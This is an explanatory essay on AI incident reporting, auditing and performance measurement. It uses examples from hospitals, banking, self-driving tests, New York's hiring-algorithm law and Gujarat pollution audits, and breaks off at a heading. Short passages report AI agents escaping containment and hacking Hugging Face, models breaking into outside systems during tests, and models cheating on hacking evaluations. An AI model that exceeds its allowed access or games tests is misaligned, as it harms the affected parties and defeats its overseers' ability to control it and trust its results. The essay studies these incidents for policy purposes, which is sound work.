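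Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites an unofficial count from Stanford University's AI Index, which analysed 362 incident reports from 2025 in two large databases, up from 233 in 2024. In a survey covered by the same index, the share of organisations that reported a drop in AI incidents rose by eight percentage points. Both trends could be real if incidents are spreading to new users while becoming rarer at organisations with good policies. Alternatively, the public might be noticing more incidents. Neither figure is adjusted for the growth in AI use, which could increase incidents even if each use became safer.

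Databases built from news coverage aren't bound by the legal threshold. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes the breach as an incident because it disrupted Hugging Face's infrastructure. But these databases miss incidents that get no publicity, and the wiki agents had been active for weeks before any journalist heard of them.

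### GovAI's proposals

Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. His main evidence is that the public learned about the recent cases from researchers, breached companies, government testers and voluntary announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reporting.

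Voluntary investigations have limits too. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what its agents had done. Mission Local reports that the groups had access to only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

Kara makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column applies the reporting equation to each of them.

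| Recommendation | Likely effect on the number of reports |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Rises, because s rises |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | Rises, because s rises |
| Require independent investigations of grave cases | Little direct effect, but reports become more informative |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Rises, because n rises |
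| Specify which data developers must keep | May rise, because investigators can reconstruct more incidents |
| Pilot a "safe harbour", which protects companies that report early and candidly | Rises, because r rises |
| Require developers to fix failures and share the lessons | Eventually falls, because I falls |

A state that adopted the whole list would almost certainly publish a much higher incident count the next year. The new count would be much more useful, but it could not be compared with the old one. Politicians who vote for such a reform should expect to be asked why incidents have risen so sharply.

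Reporting near misses would probably make the biggest difference. The *Safety & Security Chapter* defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under that code, developers have to report near misses only as background in a report about an actual serious incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats near misses as incidents in their own right. Near misses should also be far more common than disasters, so they would give a regulator of a few frontier developers more data to learn from.

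Arnold and Llerena would instead ask whether an event changes what the government or the public understands about risk. They also point out that if a company's duty to report depends on what its own risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has an incentive to assess less and so avoid reporting. They suggest setting minimum requirements, replacing some urgent reports with regular ones, and allowing cases to be combined and anonymised.

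### Do hospitals that report more do better?

If filing many incident reports can be a sign of honesty, the organisations that report most might also be the safest. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals. From 2003, England's National Reporting and Learning System collected reports of patient safety incidents, including incidents that did no harm.

Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting*, compared the reporting rates of England's acute hospitals with other data about them. Reporting rose steadily in the 18 months after a hospital joined the system, though joining is unlikely to have made care more dangerous. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better safety culture results in the national staff survey and better risk-management ratings from the body that insured them against negligence claims. Reporting rates had no apparent association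 with standardised death rates, which adjust for how ill the patients are.

Howell and colleagues (2015) examined whether reporting rates can be used to compare the safety of hospitals. They analysed nearly 5.9 million reports collected over a decade, about 70% of which described incidents that caused no harm. Hospitals that reported more faced fewer litigation claims per bed, but reporting rates were not significantly associated with death rates or patient satisfaction. Reporting was higher where staff said that the hospital kept reports confidential and gave feedback, though these correlations were weak (0.26 at most). The researchers concluded that reporting rates should not be used to judge a hospital's safety.

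The evidence suggests that hospitals that report more incidents tend to have a more open culture, though part of this link may be circular because the staff survey asked about incident reporting itself. The evidence doesn't establish that these hospitals harm fewer patients. The death rates don't prove that reporting is useless either, because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with safety incidents, so even a real improvement in safety might barely change the rates.

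Incident counts are hard to interpret partly because many incidents go unreported. Sari and colleagues (2007) checked patients' case notes at one large English hospital and found that the routine reporting system had picked up only about 5% of the incidents that harmed patients. A hospital starting at that level would double its count if it persuaded staff to report 10%, even if no more patients were harmed.

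An AI regulator could copy the staff survey more easily than the statistics. The EU's code already lists anonymous surveys, in which employees say whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, as one sign of a healthy risk culture. If a developer files few reports and its employees say they are afraid to speak up, the regulator should worry about the low count.

### When fines produce too many reports

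Penalties for failing to report are an obvious response to a low number of incident reports, but they can cause problems. The economist Előd Takáts examined these problems in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), an International Monetary Fund working paper about money laundering.

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and they face fines if they fail to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. A bank is never certain, so it has to decide how suspicious a transaction must be before it files. In a simplified version of the model, the bank files whenever

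p × F > c

where p is the probability that silence will lead to a fine, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. If filing costs $100 and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports anything with a probability above 1%. If the fine is $1 million, it reports anything above 0.01%, which may be nearly everything.

The bank's reports are valuable because they show the government which transactions the bank considers suspicious. If there are no fines for failing to report, the bank reports nothing and the government learns nothing. Enormous fines lead the bank to report every transaction, which tells the government hardly more because it still has to search through them all itself. The most useful fine is therefore somewhere in between.

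Suppose that chatbot companies notice 1,000 odd events in a year, 20 of which are serious, and that the Chatbot Safety Office can investigate 40. Under moderate fines for failing to report, the companies report the 40 most worrying events, including 16 serious ones, and the Office investigates them all. Under heavy fines, they report all 1,000. If the Office can't tell which reports are serious and picks 40 at random, it will investigate an average of 0.8 serious events a year (40 × 2%), down from 16, even though reports have risen 25-fold.

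Takáts found American data consistent with this. As fines for failing to report rose, banks filed many more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things also changed over the same years, including prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001, so the data don't prove the model.

His remedies for over-reporting are lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage banks from filing needlessly. GovAI's safe harbour addresses under-reporting by making it less risky to report. California has hardly any reportable incidents, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for developers with revenues above $500 million, so it is much closer to having too few reports than too many. The risk of too many would grow if lawmakers both required developers to report near misses and imposed large fines. Arnold and Llerena's approach would reduce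 that risk by asking for brief reports on a wide range of events and detailed disclosures on only a narrow range.

The model also assumes that a regulator learns little from a report beyond the fact that the bank filed it. With good descriptions, a regulator can sort 1,000 reports far better than chance, so the quality of the reporting form matters as well as the size of the fine.

### How often a human took over

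For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to count their own disengagements in annual reports, which the state published. A disengagement happened when the technology failed and the car left autonomous mode, or when the test driver had to take control for safety. Newspapers ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

A falling rate of driver takeovers could mean that the software had improved, or that the company had moved its tests to quieter roads or told its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous mistakes in 10,000 miles. A cautious driver takes over 30 times, including for all ten mistakes. An overconfident driver takes over only five times, leaving five of the mistakes uncorrected. The second driver's record looks six times better, but the car is more dangerous with that driver.

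Companies also had to decide which takeovers counted. Apple reported an average of about one disengagement every 1.1 miles for 2018, among the worst results that year. Partway through the year, it began counting only "important" takeovers, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. On that basis, it had about one every 2,000 miles. Engineering work could not have improved the cars that much in a few months. Waymo, whose rate was among the lowest, said publicly in 2020 that the measure gave no useful insight into its technology. Its criticism carries some weight because it did well on the measure.

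The count of driver takeovers also covered less of the driving as the technology matured. It applied only to testing, so once a company had permission to run a commercial service, the reports left out that service's miles. Cars with no driver on board also have nobody to take over.

The draft replacement rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles published for comment in April 2025 would have companies report other events, such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in the road. Interpreting these reports still requires a definition of each event and a count of miles driven. But a sensor can record hard braking whether or not anyone thinks it was important, and other drivers can see a car that has stopped in the road.

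## Who checks the numbers, and what have the checks found?

New York City has enforced its rules on hiring algorithms since July 2023, long enough for an outside auditor to examine the results. Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer relies heavily on its output. Every year the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by sex and race, and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

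The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the Department received very few complaints about hiring software in its first two years of enforcement. The Department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Judging by these figures, nearly every employer in New York seemed to be obeying the law.

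In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a report on the same two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32 companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Calling the complaint line

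Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of the auditors' method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors interviewed staff at the Department and two other city agencies, read its procedures and reviewed call-centre records. They also called 311, the city's general hotline, posing as members of the public with a complaint about hiring software.

Three quarters of these test calls never reached the Department. Many went to other agencies, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not enter the system as complaints about hiring software. The auditors also found the online instructions unclear, and the Department had done little to publicize the law.

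Misdirected calls can explain only part of the shortage of complaints. If three quarters of real calls were also misdirected, the true number of phone complaints would be four times the recorded number, which would still be small. Most potential complaints are probably never made, because rejected candidates rarely know that software played a part. The law requires employers to notify candidates, but an employer that illegally sends no notice also deprives them of their best clue that there is something to complain about.

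Suppose that 1,000 candidates a year have grounds for complaint, 5% of them realise it, and 10% of those call the hotline. That makes five calls, of which about one gets through. (All these numbers are invented except the share of calls that get through.) Repairing the hotline completely would raise the number of calls that get through from one to five. If half the candidates knew about the software, about 12 calls would get through without any repair.

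### One problem or seventeen

The 32 reviews are a better test of the Department's work because its staff and the auditors looked at the same companies. The auditors found 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

If all 17 violations are real, the Department detected about 6% of them. The true rate could be higher, because the auditors called the violations "potential" and nobody has fully investigated them. But even if only four held up, the Department would have caught one in four. The count also doesn't give a violation rate for companies, since one company may account for several violations.

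According to DLA Piper, the Department's reviewers did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or its arrangement to consult the city's technology office. This may explain the gap. The auditors presumed that the same shortcuts affected reviews beyond these 32.

The Department found all 32 companies through lists of employers that had published bias audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The reviews therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, and excluded any that had ignored the law entirely.

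### The agency's reply

The Department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. Its point about resources is fair, since it also enforces many other laws and examining hiring software takes specialist skill. Its claim about non-compliance is much weaker, because its evidence came from a hotline that lost most test calls and from reviews that missed most of what the auditors noticed. It would therefore have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

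The Department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, and regular use of the technology office's experts. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors identified. Without that research, the Department won't know how much of a low complaint count reflects good behaviour by employers.

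Timko and Schmidt wrote for the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers. Both firms benefit if employers expect tougher enforcement, which is a reason to discount their predictions somewhat. However, their accounts agree on the main findings.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the Department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and that it plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The following month the Department and two other city agencies issued a joint policy statement that companies remain responsible for violations even if they relied on an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens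 Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

It is not yet clear whether this will produce more cases under Local Law 144. If it does, complaints and findings will both rise from almost nothing, and for a few years the increase will be evidence about the Department's enforcement rather than employers' compliance.

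### Why a missing audit was not a violation

Researchers had tried to measure compliance with the law well before the Comptroller did. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. Acting as job seekers, the students looked for the audit results and notices the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

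The researchers declined to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Under the Department's narrow definition, the employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other sources, such as a recruiter's judgement. An employer that treats the score as the most important factor therefore needs an audit, while another that uses identical software as one factor among several does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the public cannot see how it decided.

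An employer with no audit on its website might therefore:

- use no such software
- use it in a way that falls outside the law, or believe that it does
- have no idea that the law exists
- still be looking for an auditor
- have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it
- have published the audit somewhere hard to find.

A missing document is sometimes a violation and sometimes legal. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an observer cannot tell whether the employer has broken the rule.

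The students' count isn't enough to calculate a violation rate, because it doesn't show how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 employers used such software, but 6% if 300 did.

A company that ranks candidates mainly by score can also end its duty to publish an audit without changing its software, by telling its recruiters to give other factors equal weight. The number of published audits would then fall, even though no one had broken the law and candidates might be treated no differently.

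Employers have reasons not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty for a single violation that lasts a whole year is $547,500, but an audit that shows one racial group doing badly could help someone sue for more than that under federal discrimination law. Publishing also makes an employer easy to check, as it did for the 32 companies.

Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the Department no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law does permit such investigations, but that the Department rarely conducted them. This power matters because only someone who can ask how an employer uses its software can establish that a missing audit breaks the law. The auditors showed that the Department could start by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that sell or use hiring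 software.

### Checking the data, the calculation and the claim

An auditor of a performance measure starts by checking the data, tracing a sample of entries to their sources and looking for events that were never recorded. HMRC's quality checks on compliance yield, which the National Audit Office used, were of this kind. So were the Comptroller's test calls, which showed that complaints could go uncounted.

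Next the auditor recalculates the result using the published method. The Comptroller's staff in effect did this when they reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 problems, where the earlier review had found one.

The last check is whether the number supports what people say about it. The Chatbot Safety Office's ten findings could pass the first two checks and still not show that companies had improved.

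The bias audits under Local Law 144 show the same failure in more detail. Their main figure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects members of a group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. American agencies use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

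Now suppose that another 50 candidates never stated their sex. The auditor leaves them out, as the law allows, and reports how many there were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far such gaps could change the result. For a group with n known candidates, of whom s advance, and x candidates whose group is unknown, the selection rate must lie within these limits:

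s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown candidates belong to the group and that none advanced, and the upper limit that they all belong to it and all advanced. For the invented example, with the men's rate held at 50%, the possibilities include these:

| Assumption about the 50 unknown candidates | Women who advance | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
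|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 45 of 100 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Half are women, and none of those advance | 45 of 125 | 36% | 0.72 |
| All are women, and none advance | 45 of 150 | 30% | 0.60 |
| All are women, and all advance | 95 of 150 | 63% | 1.27 |

The published ratio of 0.90 passes a check of the data, because the employer's records contain those 200 candidates, and it also passes a recalculation. But it cannot support the claim that the software treats women about as well as men, since the true ratio could be well below 0.8.

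Gerchick and colleagues applied this to 116 bias audits, all they could find from the law's first 16 months. Of these audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some candidates, and a few lacked it for far more candidates than they had it for. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but in the worst case 70% could have been below it. The researchers acknowledge that this case is unrealistic, because the candidates with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those candidates had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could fall below 0.8. That is still too many for an employer to rely on a published ratio above 0.8.

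Some auditors also gave imaginary candidates scores from a random number generator, relying on a provision in the law that allows "test data" when an employer has too few real candidates. Random scores don't depend on group, so the ratios will come out close to 1 however biased the real software is, and repeating the arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

The law also allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. Counting reports can therefore overstate the number of separate analyses, because some employers' reports appeared to repeat results from a single analysis. All the repeats the researchers identified were in audits by DCI, which produced a fifth of the reports in the sample.

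In some audit tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most successful group, as the law requires. These errors are easy to catch, but the random scores and the missing candidates are more dangerous because the resulting tables look correct.

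### Private auditors for AI companies

Employers, not the city, chose and paid the auditors who produced those reports. Governments now want private auditors to examine the AI developers too.

The value of such an audit depends on what the auditors can see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a light audit from a deep one. At the first level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify its claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

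A scale like this matters for any regulator that reports how many developers have had an audit. If three out of six developers had thorough audits at first and all six later had quick ones, the count would rise but the regulator might know less than before. Publishing the level of each audit next to the count would reveal the change.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework". One of the laws, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who carries out a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. The other, SB 813, sets criteria for "independent verification organizations", a voluntary higher tier of auditors with government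 credentials.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the conditions for registered auditors. They may not take a job in which a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. No one may work on an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the past 12 months. Auditors must state the scope of each audit, document the results and keep their records for at least ten years.

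These two laws don't require companies to have audits, although an audit can reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm. A separate California law requires child-safety audits for companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and Illinois requires audits of frontier developers.

A covered audit is also narrower than a full assessment of safety. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives its definition as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer could therefore pass by following a poor safety framework exactly.

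The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, arguing that national and international auditing standards are still developing and California would add its own. OpenAI supported the laws. Nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that moved some deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

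Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before an important part of what the auditors should check is settled.

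### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to go easy on it. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her this, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her account of their reasoning: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Access can create the same pressure as money. An outside group can study an unreleased model only if the developer grants access, and the developer may also decide what the group looks at. The two groups that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face accepted such limits.

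Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing with the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter proposing different remedies. They want evaluators to have full control over what they publish and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have.

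Compulsory audits would stop companies from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires one. Local Law 144, for example, required an independent auditor with no financial stake in the result, but it still produced audits based on random numbers.

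### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what happens when auditors are paid differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as New York's employers do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that tested whether a different arrangement would make auditors report more honestly.

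Independent technicians first measured emissions again at some of the same plants to find out how dishonest the audits were. Auditors under the old system had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they disclosed about one in eight. Their reported readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if the readings were genuine.

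The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which moved to the new system at random while the rest kept the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not withhold payment for bad news.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
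- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The plants with the highest emissions made most of the cuts. Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, the new rules explain these results much better than a general improvement in Gujarat's industry would.

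Reported violations rose at the plants with the new system while their true emissions fell. At the plants with the old system, auditors kept reporting that the law was almost always obeyed. A regulator that saw only the auditors' reports would have wrongly concluded that the plants with the new system were doing worse.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because nearly all of them began at the same time. Random assignment might have achieved little if the plants had still controlled payment, and so might a central fund if nobody had checked the readings.

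California's new rules cover less than Gujarat's. They exclude auditors with obvious conflicts, but they appear to let the audited company choose and pay any of the others. The pooled fund that Siegel-Singh proposes would change who pays. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few frontier developers and few organisations able to audit them, and a developer could object to opening its systems to an auditor that also works for a rival. Repeating an audit is also harder than putting a second probe in a chimney and comparing two numbers, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. The ten years of records that California requires would at least let someone see how the first auditor reached a conclusion.

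## How do rewards and penalties distort the numbers?

When plants in Gujarat stopped choosing and paying their own auditors, the auditors reported more violations, even though the plants were polluting less. Incentives can similarly distort any performance measure used to decide who gets money, a licence or a promotion.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, when he worked at the Bank of England. Central banks had noticed that money in circulation moved together with interest rates and spending, and hoped to use that pattern to steer the economy. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that using an indicator to make social decisions would corrupt the indicator and also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is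 intended to monitor". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both men. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the auditing of British universities in 1997.

These versions differ in strength. Goodhart described only a tendency, and only for statistical relationships. Campbell added that the work being measured also suffers. A hospital that falsifies its waiting times makes the figure inaccurate, but one that cancels appointments to improve the figure also harms patients. Strathern's version has no exceptions, and if it were literally true, no performance standard could work for long.

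### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a regulator tests 100 chatbots and exempts the five with the highest scores from further checks. Each score is the chatbot's true safety plus some luck, so the top five got there partly through luck. If safety and luck vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, a chatbot that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points safer than average. Higher scores still go with safer chatbots, but the regulator should expect the top five to be less safe than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can correct for the expected luck.

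Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which they learned what it meant. A chatbot that refuses 90% of dangerous questions is probably safer than one that refuses 60%. But a developer that insists on 100% may end up with a chatbot that won't answer ordinary questions about medicines. China's standard therefore also limits wrongful refusals. Similarly, more findings in the deterrence model indicate better oversight only while coverage is low.

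In causal Goodhart, a regulator changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Suppose careful developers write long safety reports because they have run many tests. If the regulator then requires 100 pages, every developer will write 100 pages, and length will no longer distinguish the careful ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to earn high scores from another model, describes the same risk. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring model may learn to give long answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

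In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims manipulates the measure, such as a developer that trains its model on the regulator's test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" as an example. The name comes from a story, which may be a legend, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A regulator that paid developers for each fault they fixed might similarly get models with many easily fixed faults.

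An AI model can also manipulate the numbers itself. According to the 2022 study, its models were not capable enough to do this, but later ones might be. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

### Rewarded for findings, or for their absence

Regulators respond to incentives too. Suppose the Chatbot Safety Office has 200 inspector-days and its budget depends on how many findings it makes. Proving that a company failed to file a document takes one day, while proving that it hid a fault in its test results takes ten. The Office can make 200 easy findings or 20 hard ones. If each missing document would have led to one injury and each hidden fault to 50, the easy findings would prevent 200 injuries and the hard ones 1,000. Judged by its number of findings, the Office would look ten times as productive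 if it chose the easy cases, even though it would prevent only a fifth as many injuries.

The same budget rule discourages prevention. If a one-page guide persuaded 30 of the companies that break the testing rule to obey it, the Office would make about 12 fewer findings at 50% coverage and an 80% detection rate (30 × 0.5 × 0.8). In the deterrence model, an agency that wanted as many findings as possible would stop increasing enforcement when findings peaked.

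Rewarding a regulator for low findings has the opposite problem, because an agency that inspects nobody finds nothing and gets the best score. Inspectors can also reduce findings less blatantly by announcing visits in advance, choosing companies with good records, or giving informal advice where they would once have recorded a violation. None of these choices requires falsifying anything, and each is sometimes sensible.

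Companies that must report incidents face the second incentive, because searching old records can only raise their count. Some companies search anyway. Anthropic, for example, searched its records for further cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

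That result is more informative than a low count from a company that never looked. If the scan caught only half of such incidents, it would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones. But the test is small, and Anthropic knew what those four incidents looked like when it searched for more.

Knowing who benefits from a number helps readers interpret it. A rise in findings is more convincing when the agency reporting it gets no credit for them, and a fall is more convincing when it shrinks the agency's budget.

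### An inspector with two tasks

Easy cases crowd out hard ones even when the inspector is conscientious. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), an economics paper about workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers for test scores gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

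Here is a small version of the model with invented numbers. An inspector spends *a* hours a week on routine checks, which produce findings, and *b* hours investigating hidden faults, which rarely do. The Office pays a bonus, *w*, for each hour's worth of routine findings. The inspector chooses the hours that maximise

30(a + b) + w × a − ½(a² + b² + a × b)

The first term is the satisfaction of doing the job, which is why the inspector works even without a bonus. The second is the bonus. The last is fatigue, which grows faster the longer the inspector works. Because the fatigue term includes a × b, an hour on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring.

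The best choice is a = 20 + 4w/3 and b = 20 − 2w/3. Suppose also that the public benefit is a × b, because each kind of work makes the other more useful. Routine checks show investigators where to look, but achieve little if nobody follows up.

| Bonus (w) | Hours on routine checks | Hours on hidden faults | Total hours | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 7.5 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 450 |
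| 15 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 400 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Findings rise down the table because routine hours do. The small bonus does some good, but at a bonus of 15 the public is no better off than with no bonus, even though findings have doubled. At 30, the inspector works 20 extra hours a week and produces three times as many findings, but nobody investigates hidden faults.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best reward for a measurable task can be weak, or zero, if the task competes with important work that nobody can measure. They offered this as one reason so many employers pay a fixed wage. The conclusion depends on that competition, because without a × b in the fatigue term, the bonus would increase routine checks without affecting investigations. Similarly, in Takáts's model of bank reporting, an intermediate fine is the most useful.

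At an AI regulator, simple document checks probably compete strongly with harder reviews for staff time. Few specialists can tell whether a developer's risk assessment is any good, and those same specialists could instead complete many document checks.

### Hospital targets in England

The English health service's star ratings were close to an experiment in strong rewards. From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each hospital and ambulance service zero to three stars, mainly for meeting a short list of targets, and published the ratings. After the first ratings, the chief executives of six of the 12 hospitals with no stars lost their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the system's effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

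| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Patients should spend no more than four hours in an emergency department | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, or brought in extra staff while the government was measuring |
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The worst services managed about 40% in 2000 and nearly 70% by 2003 | A third of services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes |
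| New outpatients should get an appointment sooner | Bristol Eye Hospital met its target | It cancelled more than 1,000 follow-up appointments a month, and 25 patients lost vision over two years after delays |

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but the big improvement came after it began to count towards star ratings. Some of that improvement was only in the records. Recorded response times bunched just below eight minutes, much as the pollution readings in Gujarat bunched below the legal limit. Services also defined "life-threatening" differently, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%. They also started timing their responses at different points. California requires AI developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a developer could exploit a similar ambiguity by arguing that it discovered the incident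 later.

Bristol's result matches what the multitask model predicts. The metric counted new appointments but not follow-ups, so the hospital moved effort from follow-ups to new appointments. Many of the patients who lost vision had glaucoma or diabetes, conditions that need regular checks.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. The emergency department figures are the most convincing because visits were rising at the time, which should have made waits longer, and the National Audit Office found that patients were more satisfied.

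Later research makes the case for that target much stronger. Waits bunched just before four hours, which shows that doctors were working to meet the target. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2021), the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this bunching to estimate what would have happened without the target. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 21 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14%.

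### Safety tests as targets

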